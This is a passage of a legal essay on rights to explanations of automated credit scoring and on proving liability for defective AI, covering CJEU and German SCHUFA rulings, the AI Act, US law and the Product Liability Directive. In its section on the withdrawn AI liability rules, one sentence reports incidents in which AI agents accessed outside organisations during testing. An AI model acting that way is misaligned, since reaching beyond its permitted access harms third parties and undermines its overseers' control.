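The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's statement that lenders nearly always refuse applicants with poor scores.

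The judgment sets no percentage. If the bank turns away 990 of every 1,000 applicants below the cut-off, it clearly draws strongly on the score. If its officers approve 400 of every 1,000 after reading their files, the scoring company can reasonably argue that people made the decisions. Oddly, an applicant whose file an officer really considers may therefore lose her GDPR right to an explanation of the score, even though the score still counted against her.

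### What the explanation has to contain

In the case behind the second ruling, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not explain the refusal.

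CK won an order for a proper explanation in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had already said enough. A Vienna court then appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

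The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data concisely and intelligibly, so that they can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The scoring company therefore could not meet it by sending our applicant the eleven numbers in its network, even though this would disclose the whole network.

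The ruling also suggests that a national court could accept, as a sufficient explanation, information on how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex.

This is a sensible standard for a lay reader, but it only partly addresses the Vienna court's worry about honesty. A short, clear letter can be false, and CK had already received a score that didn't fit the refusal. The words "actually applied" rule out a false explanation, but someone with access to the model has to detect it.

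### Trade secrets

The CJEU ruled that a company relying on a trade secret to withhold an explanation must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the judges found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

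The strength of the company's case should depend on what it would have to reveal. Telling our applicant that €300 more a month would have been enough reveals a single point near the boundary between approval and refusal. A competitor couldn't copy the model from one such point, but might be able to from thousands. A scoring company therefore has a better argument against providing a website that answers unlimited what-if questions than against sending one applicant a letter.

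The procedure has a drawback for the applicant too. If only the judge sees the weights, the applicant cannot test them, and few judges could find a fault in a neural network without an expert. But the judge can at least have an expert examine the model, which the scoring company is unlikely to let the applicant do.

### The German judgments of October 2026

In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) complained in September that most German civil courts had kept their old position after these rulings and found new arguments for it. She pointed out that private credit bureaus in France are not allowed to collect data on consumers at all.

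On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases against SCHUFA. The claimant in the leading case had received a letter in October 2023 with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent its customers over the past year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the claimant's estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in scores sent to the same bank, with no explanation of the difference. The letter also rated types of data, such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "--".

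SCHUFA formally won all four appeals. The Federal Court set aside the parts of the judgments that had gone against it and sent the cases back to the appeal court in Dresden. Much of the reasoning nevertheless favours consumers.

The claimants had struggled mainly to prove that a score had influenced a bank whose files they could not see. The Federal Court held that claimants need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six regional appeal courts had required more proof. SCHUFA could not rebut the presumption merely by citing banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight the score had in practice.

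If the presumption holds, the 2023 letter was inadequate. SCHUFA must explain which criteria it uses to rate each type of data and how it weights the types against one another. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same person. It cannot refuse by making a general claim that this would reveal a trade secret.

The Federal Court found two of the Dresden court's phrases too vague to enforce: the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", and the score's "informative value". The claimants can now reword their requests, but the part of the second request that concerns the scoring model's scientific soundness will still fail, because the judges also held that the right of access does not cover it. Our applicant can therefore use this right to ask why she got her score, but not to find out how often such scores are wrong.

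The largest doubt is about the base score, a general figure SCHUFA gives to the people it scores. The leading claimant's was 20.22 per cent. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only for the information of the person scored and doesn't send it to anyone else. If so, no bank can have relied on it, and the GDPR gives no right to have it explained. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, notes that the Dresden court must now check each score separately.

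The answer may depend on how SCHUFA builds its other scores. According to an April 2025 judgment from Bayreuth, published by the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern, SCHUFA raises or lowers the base score to suit the customer's industry and the type of transaction. If the court in Dresden finds the same, it will be hard to explain a score that went to a bank without explaining the base score.

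The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now see how the model works only after they have lost out on a loan or a flat, which turns a right to control one's own data into a way of limiting damage. She is right about the effect, because someone who wants to know how SCHUFA rates her before applying for a mortgage gets her data and a number, but not the reasoning behind it.

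The wording of the GDPR does not clearly settle the matter. Article 15(1)(h) connects the right to decisions under Article 22, which supports the Federal Court's narrower reading. But it requires meaningful information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider right. The narrower reading is reasonable, though a court that wanted to let people check their scores in advance could have read the article differently.

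SCHUFA has been replacing its old scores with one based on twelve published criteria, and a new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to a February draft that would have banned all use of address data. A lender in Germany that counts time at an address against people would need to check whether the final rule still allows it.

### The right against the bank

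Our applicant also has a newer right that doesn't depend on who made the decision. Since 20 November 2026, lenders have had to comply with national rules based on the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which covers most loans of up to €100,000. Under Article 18(8), if a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation, express her view and request a review by a person. The processing only has to be involved, so the lender can't refuse on the grounds that a loan officer signed the decision.

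Article 86 of the AI Act offers something similar for decisions based on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be the scoring company | The lender | The deployer, here the bank |
| When the right arises | A solely automated decision with a serious effect | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with a serious effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
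| What she learns | The procedure and principles applied to her data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The 2026 amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk. A bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027, and that argument seems likely to succeed.

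The date will not matter for most loans. Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that, for credit scoring, the consumer credit directive therefore applies instead of Article 86. Article 86 might still help someone refused an unsecured loan of €150,000, which is too large for the directive to cover.

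A practical weakness of the directive is that it places the duty to explain on the bank, which bought the score from another company and may not know how that company calculated it. The German court saw the same gap in the *SCHUFA* case. The bank's contract should require the scoring company to give reasons for individual scores, because the bank can hardly satisfy the directive by forwarding a number.

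The man with the missed bleed gets little from these rights. The scan reader is high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 does not cover it. A radiologist read his scan, so the diagnosis was not solely automated. He can still demand a copy of his medical data under Article 15, which should include the probability of 0.08 if the hospital saved it under his name.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

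For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

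The regulation's official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, since a longer list is unlikely to help. It also lets the lender choose them by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison can change the main reason.

An advantage of the American duty is that the applicant doesn't have to prove anything about automation, but she may learn very little from the reasons she is given. The commentary says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Our applicant would naturally take "length of residence" to mean that she had not lived at her address long enough, but in the eleven-number network, staying there longer would lower her score.

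### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the bank writes to her to explain its decision, using SHAP to compare her with an approved customer. He earns €4,200 a month, owes €4,000 and has lived at his address for four years.

> Dear Madam,
>
> We have refused your loan application because your credit score was too low. The score uses your income, your debts and how long you have lived at your address. Compared with an approved customer's, your debts lowered your score the most, followed by your income. Your time at your address raised it slightly.

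Alternatively, the bank could tell her what would have changed the result.

> Dear Madam,
>
> We have refused your loan application because your credit score was too low. We used an income of €2,400 a month and debts of €12,000. If your income had been €2,700 and nothing else had changed, you would have got the loan. You would also have got it if your debts had been €11,200. If either of our figures is wrong, please send us proof.

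The first letter lists all the data that went into the score, as the CJEU requires, but omits the figures, so she can't tell whether they are correct. It also doesn't show how much each factor mattered, and it resembles the list of pluses and minuses that the German judges found inadequate. Its last sentence correctly reports the SHAP attribution but would mislead her, because she would conclude that staying at her address helps when it does the opposite.

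The second letter is much easier to act on. If she repaid €900 last month, she can prove that she owes only €11,100 and should get the loan. The letter also conveys the weighting without mathematics, since she can see that €300 more income would have had about the same effect as €800 less debt. It takes the form that the CJEU suggested a national court might accept.

But the second letter never mentions her address, even though she would also have got the loan if she had lived there for about three and a half years instead of ten. The letter omits one of the three things the bank used, so it probably fails the test too. The omission also hides her best argument. Article 18(3) of the consumer credit directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A bank would struggle to explain why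 ten years in the same home is a financial circumstance that should count against her.

A good letter would combine the two by listing all three inputs with their values and stating, for each one, what change, if any, would have been enough to change the decision. That adds only a couple of sentences, and someone at the bank might notice the absurd one before sending the letter.

The Bayreuth court chose another method and ordered SCHUFA to tell the claimant what the score would have been without each item of data. This works well for separate entries, such as an unpaid phone bill, but less well for income, because the model needs an income figure and the result would depend on which one the company chose.

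### Whether she needs an explanation or a justification

Górski thinks even a good technical explanation gives people the wrong kind of information. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show that they lead to her decision, but nobody expects her to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing.

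The same judge may consult an expert, but she cannot justify her ruling merely by noting that the expert reached a conclusion. Górski argues that a bank should likewise not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit score. He also cites experiments, including some of his own, in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Consumers will hardly understand it better, and he calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction".

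The bank could justify refusing our applicant a loan by explaining that it lends only to people who would have at least €300 a month left after their expenses and repayments. She earns €2,400, spends €1,900 and would have to repay €350, which leaves €150. She can follow this reasoning, and she can dispute the figure for her expenses or argue that the €300 rule is unreasonable.

But the bank refused her because of her score, which contains no such rule. Suppose she proves that her expenses are only €1,600, so she would have €450 left. Her score is still −0.107. If the bank refuses her again, its justification was a pretence and she has wasted her time answering it. A bank whose model penalised an ethnic group could write equally plausible letters about household budgets. Górski suggests that language models might eventually draft justifications from the details of a case, which would make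 convincing ones very easy to produce.

The phrase "actually applied" in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment matters because the law gives the person refused a right to know what the company did with her data, and a justification written afterwards cannot replace that. Judges may also have hidden motives, but an appeal court can overturn a ruling if the stated reasons are bad, whereas a refusal based on a score can stand even after every reason in the letter is shown to be wrong.

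Despite his title, Górski would keep technical information in the right to an explanation and add a justification. On that reading he is largely right. If the applicant learns that ten years at her address counted against her, the bank would also have to say why that is a fair reason to refuse a loan. If it cannot, it should stop using the factor. The bank should also be bound by any justification it offers, so that an applicant who disproves the stated reason gets a new decision.

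### Contesting the refusal

Once the applicant knows the reasons for the decision, she can correct her data, explain her circumstances and ask for a human review. She might tell the bank that her employer will pay off €5,000 of her debt in January, which could not have been included in the data behind the score. The review is of little use if the reviewer only runs the same figures through the same model. The bank needs to give the reviewer the authority to depart from the score and enough time to read the application.

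These rights vary by country, even between close neighbours. According to Rijo, the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now permits most significant automated decisions if the company offers safeguards.

If the bank refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority for free or go to court, but both are slow. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK, whose dispute was over a €10 phone contract, won a final order and then spent several more years trying to get it enforced. Few people who need a loan can wait that long, so most will depend on the first letter they receive.

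Regulators can put pressure on companies on behalf of many people at once. Rijo mentions an €825 million fine on Uber over automated decisions under Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled against Uber in 2023, finding that its human checks before dismissing drivers for suspected fraud were little more than symbolic. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for such breaches, which gives a bank a good reason to write honest letters. But fines go to the state, so an applicant who has lost money because of an unlawful refusal has to claim compensation herself.

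## Proving a claim when nobody can show how the decision was reached

The refused loan applicant can demand an explanation without proving that anyone did something wrong. To get compensation, the man with the missed bleed must prove carelessness if he sues the hospital, or a defect if he sues the software firm under the Product Liability Directive. Either way, he must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused his injury. The injury itself is easy to prove, but opacity can hide the carelessness, the defect and the causal link.

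### Why the usual evidence is missing

Suppose an engineer at the software firm mislabelled 2,000 training scans. The patient sees only a low probability, which looks the same whether the software is defective or is sound and has made one of its occasional mistakes. Even if he learns about the labels, he can't tell whether they affected his result.

Courts usually rely on people to find out why something happened. Lawyers can cross-examine a doctor and read her emails, but they can't do either with a neural network. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argues that American legal tests of intent and causation therefore stop working when a black box makes the decision. A careless person is normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and Bathaee thinks nobody can reasonably foresee what such a system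 will do. Bathaee overstates the problem, as Matthias did in a similar argument.

Bathaee's point about causation is stronger. In his example, an investor uses an opaque system to choose shares, and one of the companies it picks has lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the investor must show that it relied on the lie, but nobody knows whether the system gave the project any weight. An expert could change the inputs and see whether the decision changes, but only if the investor kept a copy of the system as it was when it chose the shares.

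Bathaee also warns that a court may dismiss a claim for lack of evidence before any expert has seen the system. He thinks making the defendant disprove the claim would not help, because the defendant can't explain the system either. This is true if the court wants an explanation, but if it wants to know how often the software misses bleeds, or what another version would have done with the same scan, the firm, unlike the patient, can find out. That is a good reason to put more of the burden on the firm, as the EU has done.

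### From a plausible claim to the firm's files

Under Article 9 of the Directive, the patient has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. He might bring the hospital's log, a second radiologist's opinion that the bleed was visible, and reports of similar misses elsewhere. He doesn't have to identify a fault in the model. The court must then order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

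A demand for everything about the model would probably fail. The patient should ask for the test results of the version that read his scan, complaints about missed bleeds, and a list of what changed between versions. According to recital 42 of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the firm may have to compile or sort evidence it already has into new documents, such as a table of missed bleeds by type. Recitals explain the Directive's articles but do not bind anyone by themselves. It is less clear whether a court could use Article 9 to make the firm run new tests.

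The firm can't withhold evidence just because it contains trade secrets. The court can black out parts of documents or limit how many people see them. It can also require the firm to present technical evidence in an understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. The firm can also ask for relevant evidence from the patient, such as medical records that might show an earlier brain injury.

Article 9 covers only the parties to the case, so a patient who sues the software firm alone can't use it to get the hospital's log. He must rely on his right to his own data or on national procedural law. He has three years to sue from when he knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the system is opaque, he may learn of the defect long after the injury, but the Directive's ten-year limit still applies.

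### What the court will presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the patient but adds rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves them. A court must presume the product was defective if the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence, the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

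The disclosure ground may not help against a firm that has deleted its old test results, because the firm can argue that they are no longer "at its disposal" and so it has not failed to disclose them. The rule on safety requirements partly helps here, because recital 46 applies it to products that lack a logging function the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duty will not yet cover a scan reader released in 2027, so this patient would need to find a breach of the medical device rules instead.

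A missed bleed is not an obvious malfunction, because even good scan readers miss some. The recital's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The software's malfunction would be obvious if it had given every patient that night a probability of exactly 0.08.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury if the injury is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Under Recital 47, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. If the software tends to miss thin bleeds along the skull and the patient had one, his disability is a typical result of the defect. The presumption should not apply if his bleed was deep in the brain, where the software works well.

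Article 10(4) applies when a claim remains excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The patient then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must presume whichever he found too difficult to prove. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and also gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The patient must argue that the difficulties exist, but he does not have to prove them or explain how the system's characteristics cause them.

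The firm can rebut every one of these presumptions:

| What the court presumes | What the patient has shown | How the firm could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The firm withheld relevant evidence | Independent tests show that the software was as safe as people could expect |
| A defect | The firm broke a relevant safety rule | The breach, such as a missing log function, did not make the software less safe |
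| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the injury | The hospital's network sent the software the wrong images |
| Causation | The software was defective and the injury is typical of the defect | A sound version also misses the bleed on his scan |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, but his claim is likely | Disclosed test data make proof feasible, or another cause is more likely |

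The Directive doesn't specify how strong the firm's evidence must be. German procedural law generally requires a party to prove the opposite of what the law presumes, so raising a doubt would not be enough there. A firm that cannot explain its model can still use tests to prove the opposite, but this is harder if it has deleted the version in question.

### Did the defect cause this miss?

Suppose the firm's files show that version 3.3 of the scan reader missed 4 bleeds in 100. A mistake in an update raised this to 10 in 100 in version 3.4.1, which read the man's scan. The court accepts that the mistake made the software defective, but version 3.3 might have missed his bleed too.

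If $s$ is the sound version's miss rate and $d$ is the defective version's, the chance that the defect was responsible for a given miss is

$$\frac{d-s}{d} = \frac{0.10-0.04}{0.10} = 0.60$$

The formula assumes that the defective version misses every bleed the sound one would have missed. If the update instead fixed two of the original four misses, the defect caused eight of the ten, and the chance that it caused an average miss rises to 80 per cent. So if the two rates are right, that chance is at least 60 per cent.

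It also assumes that nothing else is known about the man. Suppose seven of the ten misses are thin bleeds along the skull, and the defect accounts for six of those seven and none of the other three. The chance that the defect caused the miss is then 86 per cent for a man with a thin bleed and zero for a man with any other kind.

The rates may be wrong. If an expert runs both versions on the same 300 bleeds, the sound one might miss 12 and the defective one might miss those 12 and 18 more. The margin of error around the 60 per cent then runs from about 41 to 77 per cent. Even with 1,000 bleeds, it would run from about 50 to 70 per cent.

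English courts, and American courts in most civil cases, decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so 60 per cent is enough in principle. The formula gives more than 50 per cent whenever the defect more than doubles the risk. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women who had suffered blood clots sued the makers of newer contraceptive pills. The High Court found that these pills carried about 1.7 times the risk of older ones. That makes the chance that the extra risk caused a given woman's clot about 41 per cent, and the claims failed. But in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several justices of the UK Supreme Court doubted that statistics alone can prove what happened to one person.

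German judges normally have to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, so 60 per cent would usually not be enough. Article 10(4) could help the patient there, because Recital 48 contrasts "likely" with the high degree of probability that national law often requires, and 60 per cent seems to count as "likely". The EU's Court of Justice also accepted indirect evidence under the old directive in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about a vaccine and multiple sclerosis. It let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence without medical proof, but it did not allow a rule that certain facts always prove causation.

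Any all-or-nothing rule produces odd results when statistics are the only evidence. In every 100 patients, the software missed ten bleeds, six of them because of the defect. Each of those ten patients therefore has a 60 per cent chance of having been harmed by the defect, so all ten could win. If the defect had instead raised the miss rate from 4 to 7 in 100, the chance would be 43 per cent and all seven would lose, including the three it harmed. French courts avoid this in some medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance in proportion to its size.

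Software offers better evidence than statistics because an engineer can run version 3.3 on this man's scan, whereas nobody can find out what would have happened to a particular patient without a vaccine. If version 3.3 raises an alarm, the defect caused the original failure to raise one. If it doesn't, the firm has a strong defence. The later update, version 3.5.0, would be a less suitable comparison because the firm could argue that this version is better than the law required.

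Even a successful rerun does not prove that the defect caused his disability. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the radiologist would have found the bleed after an alarm, and a 75 per cent chance that treatment that night would then have prevented the disability. With only the miss rates, the chance that the defect made the difference is

$$0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.36$$

If version 3.3 raises an alarm on his scan, the first factor becomes 1 and the result rises to 60 per cent. Courts don't always multiply probabilities like this. English judges, for example, usually treat a past fact as certain once they find it more likely than not. The Directive's presumption of causation should spare the patient most of this calculation, but the firm can try to rebut the presumption with the same figures.

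### Discovery, experts and inference in the United States

An American claimant also has to start with a plausible claim, but then gets much wider access to evidence. In discovery, the evidence-gathering stage before trial, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. It can also use a subpoena, a legal order, to get evidence from outsiders. The patient could therefore get the hospital's log while suing only the software firm, and could question whoever raised the alarm threshold. Discovery is expensive, and the federal rules limit it to what is proportionate to the needs of the case.

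American law gives a claimant less help when electronic evidence has disappeared. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to keep it from the other side. The judge in the Autopilot case did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to do this. The EU presumption for withheld evidence does not require bad intent.

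The patient would also need an expert. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the testimony. They consider, for example, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An expert could answer both questions after running two versions of the software on the same scan and then on several hundred others, but would have trouble if they relied on a heat map.

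Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic example, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The rule normally requires an accident that rarely happens without carelessness and a cause under the defendant's control. A missed bleed does not easily meet these requirements, because careful radiologists and sound software both miss some, and the firm, the hospital and the radiologist each controlled part of the process. American courts also let juries infer a product defect from some accidents. This resembles the EU rule on obvious malfunctions, but a jury can usually decline to draw the inference, while an EU court must presume the defect until the firm rebuts it.

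### The withdrawn rules on fault

The Product Liability Directive's presumptions do not help the patient prove that the hospital was careless, and they do not help the loan applicant at all. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault claims. Under the proposal, national law would still have defined fault and determined which losses to compensate.

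The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If reasonable attempts to get the evidence from the defendant failed, the court could have ordered another provider or user of the system to disclose it. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, also describes a rebuttable "presumption of causality". Under Article 4, a court would have presumed that the defendant's fault influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, unless the court presumed it, and to show that the output led to the damage.

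If the hospital carelessly raised the alarm threshold, the presumption would add little, because the log already shows that the change prevented an alarm. The presumption would help more if the hospital had retrained the model badly, because nobody could trace the effect of the retraining on one scan. However, recital 15 of the proposal suggested that the directive need not cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only provided information or advice. The radiologist read the scan and the loan officer signed the refusal, so both cases might have fallen outside the directive.

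Some members of the European Parliament opposed the proposal, as did some national governments. In May 2025 the Internal Market Committee rejected it by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission had already announced in February that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so in October. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in the Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that dropping it would leave start-ups with a "fragmented patchwork" of 27 national systems. In December the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

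Members of the Parliament argued about reviving the rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. She also wanted Europe to focus on catching up with American and Chinese developers, Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

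Kokalari's reply is weak on compensation because the AI Act's fines can punish a company without compensating the victim, as Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, had pointed out in an interview before the debate. But van Sparrentak's charger is a poor example of what is missing, because the Product Liability Directive already treats defective software like a defective charger when either injures someone.

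Jahangir (2026) identifies a clearer gap in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, where she calls for rules on testing and development. She mentions reported incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside organisations during tests. An organisation cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons, and a system still in testing may not have reached the market. The 2022 proposal would have let businesses sue, but they would still have needed a fault claim under national law.

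Neither side has much evidence about competitiveness. The European Commission estimated in 2022 that its preferred approach would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The rules never took effect, so nobody can check that estimate. A revived directive would help most if it covered advice that people follow routinely and let courts order evidence from companies outside the case. It would still not help the loan applicant in countries that do not compensate her kind of loss.

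Some proposals would remove the need to prove fault. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament found both directives insufficient and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. If such a rule did not require a defect, the patient could win even if a sound version of the system would also have missed his bleed. He would still have to show that the miss led to his disability.

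### Whether a fair trial needs an explanation

Grozdanovski, in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, thinks that the EU's approach relies too much on presumptions, and he advises lawmakers and courts to "presume less, prove more". Writing about drafts of both directives, he objects that trials would focus on whether a company followed technical rules and neglect why its system produced a harmful output. If a car turned right instead of left, he argues, the people in the case need to know why that car did so, and they cannot learn this from statistics about other cars. He considers post-hoc explanations necessary for a fair trial, because a judgment should rest on facts and both sides must be able to argue about them.

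Someone who prefers presumptions could answer that the patient wants compensation, and that the court can decide whether to award it using miss rates, a rerun of his scan and rules about who bears the remaining uncertainty. The court need not know why the network's weights produced 0.08. Requiring an explanation might even make the trial less fair, because the firm could choose an explanation method that favoured it, and the patient would have to pay an expert to expose the choice.

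The American cases that Grozdanovski discusses only partly support his view. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, people sued over a Michigan system that had wrongly accused them of unemployment fraud. The court found that they could trace their injuries to the companies that had worked on the system, without requiring a post-hoc explanation. However, that system followed decision rules, so the case provides little evidence about neural networks. In an Arkansas case, disabled people lost hours of home care after the state began using an algorithm to allocate care. Some went without food or lay in soiled clothes. The state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour, but the dispute was mainly about the state's decision to make the algorithm's results binding on nurses.

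In *State v. Loomis*, the defendant challenged a judge's use of a secret risk score at his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Grozdanovski rightly worries that such reasoning is too hypothetical, since nobody can rerun a judge's decision without the score, as they could with software. Presumptions would also be a poor remedy, because Loomis wanted to challenge the grounds for his punishment, and the state had to justify it.

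His case is strongest for discrimination claims. He imagines a lender whose system favours applicants from white neighbourhoods, and asks whether it would have approved the same people if it had ignored their addresses. A presumption based on poor record-keeping would not settle that question. An expert could retrain the model without the addresses and compare the decisions, though other inputs might still act as proxies for address. This test requires access to the model and the training data, but it is much better evidence than a list of features that supposedly mattered, whether or not one calls it a post-hoc explanation.

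He is also right that defendants may need evidence. The final Product Liability Directive lets them request it from the claimant, but that will not help a firm whose scan-reading software contains another company's image model. If the defect is in that model, the firm may be unable to test it properly, and Article 9 gives the firm no right to evidence from a supplier that the patient has not sued. The firm has to secure access to that evidence in its contract with the supplier before anyone is hurt.
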